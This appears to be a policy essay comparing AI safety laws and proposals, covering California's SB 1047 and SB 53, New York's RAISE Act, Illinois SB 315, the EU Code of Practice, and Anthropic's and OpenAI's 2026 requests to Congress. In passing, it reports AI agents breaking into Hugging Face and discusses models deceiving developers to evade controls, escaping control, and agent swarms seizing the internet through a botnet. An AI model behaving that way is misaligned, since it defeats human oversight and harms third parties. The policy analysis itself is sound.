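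Under one clause, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered whether its safety plan was worse than those of competitors with comparably powerful models. If one lab improved its precautions, its rivals would therefore have been a little easier to sue, but the comparison would not have helped anyone suing if all the labs had cut back together.

### What Anthropic asked for

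Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The March version would have required developers to make "a positive safety determination" before they started training, according to CalChamber (2024), the business lobby that led a coalition against the bill. The June version would have required "reasonable assurance" that a model wouldn't pose an unreasonable risk. From 2028, it would also have required a certificate from an auditor before a company used or released a covered model. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors. The certificate requirement was the closest the bill came to licensing, because an auditor could have held up a release by refusing to sign.

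On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it didn't support the bill, but would if lawmakers made all of its proposed changes. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state penalise a company for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best precautions, and that officials with no experience of building frontier models might easily require the wrong ones. It said its leaders had spent months on its Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

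Anthropic wanted each company to publish a safety plan and be honest about whether it followed the plan. The state would not decide what the plan contained. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August. The table compares some of Anthropic's requests with the bill that the legislature passed.

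| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Before harm, act only against missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Penalties require harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions can address any violation |
| Make the quality of the plan a factor in liability | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with some powers moved to an existing agency |
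| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Remove the rule on uniform prices for AI and computing power | Removed |
| Remove the duty on cloud companies to check customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept at 72 hours |
| Exclude contractors from whistleblower protection | Contractors still protected |

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original version and Anthropic's own proposal. The company believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it wasn't certain. It also thought companies like itself could probably manage the burden, though the letter did not ask Newsom to sign.

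### Did the amendments make the bill workable or weak?

There is a good case that the amendments made the bill workable. The old standard of "reasonable assurance" could have been impossible to meet, because nobody knew how to demonstrate that a very capable model was safe. The final bill required "reasonable care", which courts already apply in negligence cases. Removing the new agency also addressed a fear that officials with a vague mandate would keep changing the rules. Wiener said he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*.

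The amendments also removed much of the deterrent, because a company whose negligence didn't lead to a catastrophe would usually have paid no penalty. Injunctions were still available before a catastrophe, and Anthropic complained about that. Platformer therefore slightly overstated the change when it reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

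Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a lab spends $1 billion on computing power and skimps on safety, creating a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost it $5 billion in damages. Its expected damages are $50 million. Under the earlier version of the bill, the state could also have sought a penalty of about $100 million as soon as it caught the lab, for a total of $150 million. Under the final version, the lab would owe that penalty only if the disaster happened or was imminent, so the expected penalty falls to $1 million and the total to $51 million.

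Anthropic's own argument shows a bigger problem with relying on liability. The company wrote that its approach should appeal to honest sceptics, who could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, though "at their own peril". But a lab that thinks a catastrophe is impossible doesn't expect to be held liable for one, so it would keep racing while more worried labs spent time on precautions. Liability would do little for a company that wants the law to restrain its rivals, and a catastrophe would also harm people outside the lab that caused it.

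Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI called the amendments "more about optics than substance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). He said they might appease a couple of leading companies but did little for universities and open-source developers.

On balance, the bill became easier to obey and did less to restrain racing between developers, although it still banned unreasonable risk. Anthropic deserves some blame for this, because it had asked for the change to penalties. It did not ask in July for the auditor's certificate to be removed, but the final bill dropped that too.

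Anthropic's position in 2024 left room for Amodei's request in June 2026 for government power to block releases, although the two look inconsistent. In its August 2024 letter, the company wrote that more prescriptive rules could make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once best practices were better established. Amodei made his request 22 months later, which fits that timing. But the testing problems that Anthropic admitted in February 2026 suggest that the science hadn't matured as much as the company had hoped.

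### Google, Meta and the investors

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. SB 1047 would have turned a similar promise into law for every company whose models passed the bill's thresholds. If these companies worried mainly that less careful rivals would break the promise, they had a reason to support the bill.

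Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Microsoft, which had proposed licensing in 2023, also sent a lengthy letter, and The Markup groups it with the opponents. Companies are more comfortable with voluntary promises partly because they decide what those promises mean, whereas a court could have decided what the bill required.

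Meta's objections were more specific. In a June letter, its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He pointed out that the safety tests the bill called for had no established benchmarks. He was right, and Anthropic had made a similar complaint, but the lack of benchmarks would also have been a reason to doubt the promises made in Seoul.

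The bill posed a real difficulty for open-weight developers such as Meta, which was publishing the weights of its Llama models. Wiener's shutdown rule covered only copies that the developer controlled, so Meta wouldn't have had to switch off Llama on other people's computers. But the ban also took account of what outsiders might do with modified copies. Meta couldn't recall weights once they were published, so it would have had to decide correctly before releasing them, and this is also the safety reason for the ban.

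Venture investors focused on the bill's effect on start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that his bill would hinder innovation and investment. More than 130 founders signed a letter from the start-up funder Y Combinator claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener disputed this. The criminal provision concerned lying to the state about a model, and he later removed it. Few start-ups would spend $100 million on computing power for one model. But many rely on free open-weight models, so their warning that Meta might stop publishing such models was a stronger argument.

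Google and Meta spent months opposing SB 1047, which suggests they did not expect it to favour them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and former Google Cloud scientist, worried that the bill "might protect the Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Imbue, a much smaller developer that thought it might one day be covered, supported the bill. Imbue said that frontier developers could adopt robust safety practices and remain competitive, according to *Support for SB 1047*, a website for the bill's backers.

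### Musk and the labs' employees

On 26 August, two days before the Assembly vote, Elon Musk wrote on X that it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill. Musk was suing OpenAI, which opposed the bill, so he may have enjoyed supporting it. But the bill would probably also have covered the next models from his own company, xAI, which was building an enormous data centre in Memphis, and he endorsed it without first asking for changes.

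Many people inside the labs disagreed with their employers. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article about the bill, says that at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom on 9 September, urging him to sign it. The signatories knew more than most outsiders about how the labs handled safety, and current employees took a risk by contradicting their companies in public. But they were volunteers and a small fraction of the workforce, so we can't infer from the letter what the typical employee thought.

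Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI that year, also supported the bill. He told CalMatters that in 2022 Microsoft had deployed an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that safety procedures required. He said SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. His claim about the bill seems doubtful, since outside estimates put even GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the bill's threshold. He argued more broadly that companies shouldn't be trusted to follow their own procedures when a lot of money is at stake. Wiener made a similar argument in hearings, saying that nobody knew who would be running these companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face.

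### Would OpenAI have accepted a federal law instead?

On the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener in a letter that it shared his goal of safe frontier AI but thought only the federal government should regulate it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with biological and nuclear risks, and that states would compete with them for scarce talent. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers might leave California.

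Some of this is persuasive, because a state attorney general's office has few weapons scientists and 50 different safety regimes would waste a lot of effort. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had also asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. But Wiener's bill dealt with part of the problem. Developers would have had to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, and the state's audit rules could not conflict with that guidance. The bill also would not have applied where federal law pre-empted it, so Congress could have replaced it at any time.

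The threat that companies would leave California was weaker. Wiener recalled that technology companies had said everyone would leave if the state passed its 2018 privacy law, but they stayed.

Wiener complained that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That is a little unfair, because Kwon did object to state officials enforcing the rules. But he didn't say the tests were too strict or the thresholds too low. If his only objection was to the level of government, OpenAI should have been willing to support the same duties in a federal bill.

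Kwon named three federal bills that the company supported. He said the Future of AI Innovation Act would give the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, the CREATE AI Act would widen access to research resources, and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act would train workers. He didn't suggest that any of them would require a developer to test a model or stop a dangerous release. He also cited President Biden's executive order on AI and the companies' voluntary commitments. The Republican platform had already promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

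A stronger federal proposal already existed. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had published their framework for a licensing body that September. Kwon mentioned neither, so OpenAI's letter fails the test of offering a federal substitute of similar strength. The letter also makes the company's earlier position harder to defend. In 2023 OpenAI could say that it wanted strict rules for future models and light ones for existing products, but it opposed SB 1047 even though the bill targeted future models and was milder than licensing.

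Anthropic didn't name a strong federal bill in its letters either, but it wasn't using one as a reason to reject California's. It agreed that national security might be best handled at the federal level "in theory", but correctly doubted that Congress would act in time. Amodei was still asking for a national law in November 2026.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 but did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

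His chief complaint was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give people "a false sense of security". The bill's wording gives this criticism some force. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation. The amount of computing power that triggered the law was therefore

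minimum FLOP = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million ÷ price per FLOP)

If 10^18 FLOP cost $1, the bill's thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million coincide. If the price halved, the bill would have applied only above 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so cheaper computing would have exempted more powerful models. Three months after the veto, DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost less than $6 million. V3 showed how much a developer could do for far less than $100 million, though it wasn't necessarily dangerous.

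But a flaw in the threshold is a reason to cover more models, yet Newsom also worried about curtailing innovation. The threshold existed largely to protect small developers. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. An incomplete law could still have reduced the risk from the models it covered.

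Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. IBM made a similar case in 2023 for regulating uses, and both arguments have the same weakness, since one model has many uses. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi objects that nobody can enforce rules on how people use such systems if developers build them unsafely.

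In 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, which relied mostly on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it, saying that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued SB 1047. Anthropic had been less critical in its letter to Newsom, where it noted that SB 1047 would let each company decide the details of its own safety plan.

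## What did the laws that passed require, and who supported them?

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York and Illinois then passed laws modelled partly on it. All three laws require a large developer to publish and follow a safety plan, but the developer decides most of what the plan contains.

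### What SB 53 requires

Compute used for any later fine-tuning counts toward SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

The statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

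The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerously capable, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of using models internally. California leaves the danger levels and safeguards to the company. When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

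Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

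SB 53 also forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or that makes a false statement about its safety measures. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but the section on fines doesn't cover them. Amodei's claim that the law exempts these companies was therefore closer to the truth than their duties alone suggest.

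### What California dropped

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous models** | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| **Audits** | Every year from 2026 | None |
| **Incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Cloud companies** | Must identify large customers | No such duty |
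| **Contractors who report dangers** | Protected | Not protected |
| **Maximum fine** | 10 percent of a model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

An earlier version of SB 53 was also stricter. It required independent audits from 2030, allowed fines of up to $10 million and covered companies with revenue above $100 million. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists what legislators removed "to address opposition concerns". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

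SB 53 looks a lot like the alternative to SB 1047 that Anthropic proposed in July 2024, since it penalises companies that have no plan, ignore their plan or lie about it. It also includes three requested changes that Wiener had refused in 2024, on the 15-day deadline, contractors and cloud companies. SB 53 is tougher than SB 1047 in one respect, because the attorney general can fine a company for ignoring its plan even if nothing has gone wrong.

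Legislators also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Within a year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack didn't injure anyone, and *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to it. Wiener now calls that a mistake.

### Who supported SB 53?

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three days after the amendments that removed the audits. It argued that without a law, labs might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This applies the collective-action argument to disclosure instead of speed. Anthropic also said that the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did, so the company gave up little by supporting it. But the bill could still stop companies from publishing less in the future.

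In OpenAI's 11 August letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's rules if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. He didn't mention SB 53 by name. OpenAI had already agreed to work with CAISI and had said it would sign the Code. Lehane fairly argued that a state can't match federal agencies at testing that needs classified information. But because either option would have been enough, a voluntary agreement with CAISI could have replaced every duty California imposed.

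SB 53, as Newsom signed it, contains a much narrower version of this idea. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard instead of the law's incident-reporting rules, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict. After the signing, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). Meta called the law "a positive step".

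The committee's analysis of 11 September does not list Google, Meta or OpenAI among the registered supporters or opponents. But all three, along with the investor Andreessen Horowitz, warned against state AI laws, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025). Trade associations opposed the bill more openly. The Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, while TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless legislators amended it. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, whose members include some of the big AI companies, asked Newsom to veto the bill, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

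The bill's opponents disagreed about what was wrong with it. CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that it exempted small companies that might build dangerous models, and cited DeepSeek. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz warned that it might squeeze out start-ups. Legislators could hardly have satisfied both, since covering more small companies would have increased the risk to start-ups.

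In September 2026, Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. OpenAI's record before the signing doesn't support this, because it did not endorse the bill and had asked for alternatives to state rules. Reports differ on how openly it resisted. GovTech names OpenAI and Meta among the bill's most vocal opponents, but Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures* cites Politico as saying that neither opposed it publicly. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, says OpenAI consistently worked to weaken it. Calvin isn't neutral, since OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on the law. But Politico also reports that the California and New York laws largely reflect OpenAI's preferences, after substantial input from its lobbyists.

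Lehane's statement is accurate for the period after the law passed. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into another company's systems. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, who thinks the new requirements could create a "moat" against smaller developers but might still be necessary.

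### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version was much tougher than SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also banned releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that legislators amend it. The final law kept the 72-hour deadline but dropped the ban and cut the fines by 90%. Calvin says OpenAI pressed Hochul to bring the act close to California's law.

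Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, followed in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed** | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| **Takes effect** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
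| **Annual independent audit** | No | No | Yes |

The annual audit is the main addition in Illinois. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no similar requirement in the California or New York laws. Springfield Business Journal reports that New York requires a single audit when a company first becomes large enough to be covered. However, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes an audit requirement that New York removed after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, which may explain the conflicting accounts.

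The Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its own standards. TechNet objected that the auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" because no national standards exist. An auditor can easily verify that a company ran a promised test, but it is harder to verify that its safeguards were "appropriate", so the difficulty of the audit depends on how precisely the company writes its plan. A vague plan would make a bad audit result less likely.

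California then passed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a process for the state to designate independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 sets registration and independence rules for AI auditors. Neither law specifies when a developer must stop. Lehane endorsed both bills on 9 September 2026, only after the legislature had passed them, and Newsom signed them the same day, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Lehane said OpenAI had reconsidered some of the bills it now supported because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

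### Reverse federalism

Lehane calls OpenAI's state strategy "reverse federalism". The company encourages large states to pass similar laws instead of waiting for Congress to write a national one. Developers then have to follow roughly the same rules everywhere, and Congress can later adopt them. Lehane told Politico during the 2026 Illinois session that the aim was for big states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard in practice. Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40 percent of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026).

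OpenAI had asked the federal government in March 2025 to pre-empt such laws, but Congress hadn't done so. Lehane told Politico that the three states were going to regulate anyway and the question was what kind of rules they would choose. He modelled the strategy on data privacy, where industry lobbyists won nearly identical laws in many states. Many privacy advocates consider those laws too favourable to the industry, partly because they don't let people sue over violations.

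A common standard would save companies from writing different reports for each state and could spread good rules quickly. But it could also spread the first law's weaknesses. New York brought its law closer to California's weaker one when it cut its fines and dropped its ban. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

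Illinois, by contrast, moved towards stricter rules. Calvin had expected OpenAI to ask the state to copy the California and New York laws, without audits, and was pleasantly surprised when it supported the stricter bill. If other states copy Illinois, reverse federalism will have raised the standard. Lehane wrote in September that harmonisation didn't mean "freezing requirements in place".

### The European Code of Practice

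The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are in this group.

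By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised other parts, especially those on copyright, as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Both companies must still comply with the Act, and a developer that doesn't sign the Code must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

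The safety chapter goes further than SB 53. A company that signs it must define the level of risk it will accept, and may develop, train, release or use a model only if the risks are within that level. The company writes the definition itself, though the EU's AI Office can challenge it. The signatories therefore accepted something closer to a limit on development than any of the three American states requires.

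### How far do these laws bind developers?

SB 53 is binding because it imposes legal duties with a penalty, but the only part of it that could prevent the release of a dangerous model is the developer's own framework. For example, a company might commit in its framework not to release a model that fails a biological-weapons test until it has added safeguards. If the company releases the model without them, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for that violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten and a half minutes.

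A developer that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The company could therefore also legally drop its promise, release the model the next day and explain the change weeks later, provided it made no false statements in the meantime, though bad publicity might deter it.

Of the three state laws, only SB 53 took effect in 2026, and it seems unlikely to have delayed a model by more than the time needed to finish a report. OpenAI said that stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the company adopted those precautions on its own initiative. California's first public summary of critical safety incidents isn't due until 2027, so there is little evidence yet on how the law works in practice.

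A developer can also leave its most important promises out of its legal compliance plan. Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, before any other major developer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. thezvi complains that this showed Anthropic would write one submission for the law and a different one "for real".

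A company may have an innocent reason for keeping two documents, since a voluntary policy can cover risks that the statute leaves out. But the fine applies only to promises in the legal framework, which weakens Anthropic's claim that SB 53 would make developers accountable for their commitments. If the pledge to pause appeared only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could drop it in February 2026 without breaching its SB 53 framework. California could require companies to include all their published safety promises in the legal framework, but they might respond by making fewer promises.

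## What have developers asked Congress for in 2026?

Among AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the most detailed proposals for federal law in 2026. In June, Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block model releases. Its draft bill in October defined that power narrowly, but in November Amodei asked for a much broader power that covered training. In June, OpenAI opposed government approval of new models. It called for mandatory rules in September and proposed a limit on superintelligence in November, but didn't say who would enforce the limit.

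### Testing models like airplanes

On 10 June Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explained why Anthropic had recently asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024 the company suspected that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons or escape human control, but it couldn't tell how these dangers would appear or how best to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. (He didn't mention that he had suggested compulsory testing to the Senate in 2023.)

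By June 2026 he thought the risks had arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability he considered a threat to banks, critical infrastructure and national security. Anthropic wrote on a companion page, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk of any such kind, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei also wanted security standards for model weights and protection against political favouritism and arbitrary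 decisions.

Amodei compared his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes it sound stricter than it is. The FAA must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, so the plane can't enter service if the agency does nothing. Amodei asked for compulsory tests and a power to block, but he didn't list a requirement to wait for approval.

A power over release would also address the fourth risk poorly. The government could block the release of a model that was dangerously good at AI research, but the developer could still use that model to build its next one.

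Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might soon look less like airplanes and more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon. He said this would call for more aggressive rules. He didn't want to get ahead of the evidence then, but he asked for such rules less than six months later.

### OpenAI's Blueprint

A week before Amodei's essay, Altman was in Washington urging Congress not to require developers to get government approval before releasing a model, though he had asked the Senate for a licensing agency three years earlier. *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by ARY News, adds that he wanted more money for the Commerce Department's testing programme and more scientists with expertise in fields such as cybersecurity and biological weapons.

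OpenAI's *Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* fits this position. Lehane summarises it as a federal framework with common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear rules on reporting incidents, and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its central measure is the compulsory CAISI evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology found that CAISI could not block a release or delay it past a deadline. If five labs each released four models in a year and CAISI had time for six full evaluations, the other 14 models could go on sale without one.

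The institute also pointed out that the Blueprint assumes a new industry of private assessors, although a government team might work faster and more independently with only about five labs to assess.

An evaluation without a veto still has some value. A company that released a model after CAISI had warned it of a serious danger would have trouble defending itself in court if the harm occurred. But a company that feels it has to race could accept that legal risk.

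On 9 September, Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation. He wrote that governments should set shared safety standards for when and how development should slow or stop, and that labs should put those standards ahead of capability growth when the two conflicted. This was a stronger request than the Blueprint's, but he named no agency that could order a lab to stop, and he referred back to the Blueprint for the details of federal law. He asked Congress to act before it adjourned and promised that OpenAI would support serious bills even if it would have designed them differently, but he didn't endorse a particular federal bill.

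A few days later, Altman said that the safety frameworks labs had written in earlier years focused mostly on deploying finished models, and that attention now had to shift to how labs develop and evaluate models, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. His argument counts against his company's own plan, because it implies that an evaluation just before release comes too late.

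In an interview reported around the start of October, Altman described OpenAI's approach to regulation as "lighter-touch" than Anthropic's. He thought the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, but not a catastrophic risk such as a serious loss of control (The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*). He also rejected the idea that a single San Francisco lab should hold the technology and hand out its benefits to avoid the risks (Infostart's *Manipuláció és megtévesztés*, 2026). That idea doesn't fairly describe what Anthropic has asked Congress for. Amodei's June proposal would not have covered minor scams and hacks, and would have given the government the power to block. The two companies' requests differ mainly in whether an official may overrule a developer.

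### Anthropic's October bill

Amodei set more ambitious aims in his September essay than in his June essay but asked for less legislation. He called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. He looked to companies to coordinate limits on pace, with government support where antitrust law stood in the way. He explained in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that laws take time to pass, so companies should set standards together in the meantime.

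He said he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023 because researchers would have learned little from models that couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. He wanted to slow down now because he thought one or two more years of alignment research with today's models could greatly reduce the danger.

Five weeks later, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. The company confirmed this on 16 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Developers would have to test their models, write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. The government could stop a model only in this way:

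1. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically assess the lab and its models.
2. If they find an "imminent enumerated risk", they have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. The department may ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.
4. The judge decides.

The danger must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Automated AI research, the fourth risk on Amodei's June list, is not included.

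The figures come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks a company's safety plan must cover. There, a "material" risk is enough. Anthropic would use them to decide when the government may intervene, and the risk would have to be imminent. The same figures are a reasonable threshold for a planning document but a very demanding one for an emergency order.

If a model has a 2 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage over the next two years, the expected damage is $10 billion, ten times the bill's figure. But a judge might well decide that a 2 percent risk over two years is not imminent. The danger Amodei warned about in September might not count as imminent either. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By the time that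 danger was clearly imminent, a court order might be too late.

The 72-hour limit also applies only after the evaluators have finished their assessment. That could take weeks, during which customers could be using the model.

Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved, because the government had used export controls to make it withdraw two models. The restrictions took effect on 12 June, and customers got access back on 1 July, according to The News International. Under the draft, no department, agency or officer other than Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, and Commerce would need the court. This would protect any developer from an administration that disliked it, but it would also leave other agencies unable to act if they spotted a danger that Commerce had missed.

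Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier labs had done, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill with tiered requirements. Both comparisons were right, since the proposal would have given the government a power that OpenAI's Blueprint did not, but would almost never have let the government use it.

### The wait before a model can help build the next one

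Amodei's five principles of 30 November go well beyond the October draft. He argued that they should be compulsory because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public (Diario TI). The most unusual is the waiting period, which Parekh believes no other chief executive of a frontier lab had proposed.

The 60-to-90-day wait would begin when a company had trained a model "significantly more capable" than its predecessors, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Amodei compared the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

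Since the previous model would remain available, the real delay depends on how much better the new one is at AI research:

delay = waiting period × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

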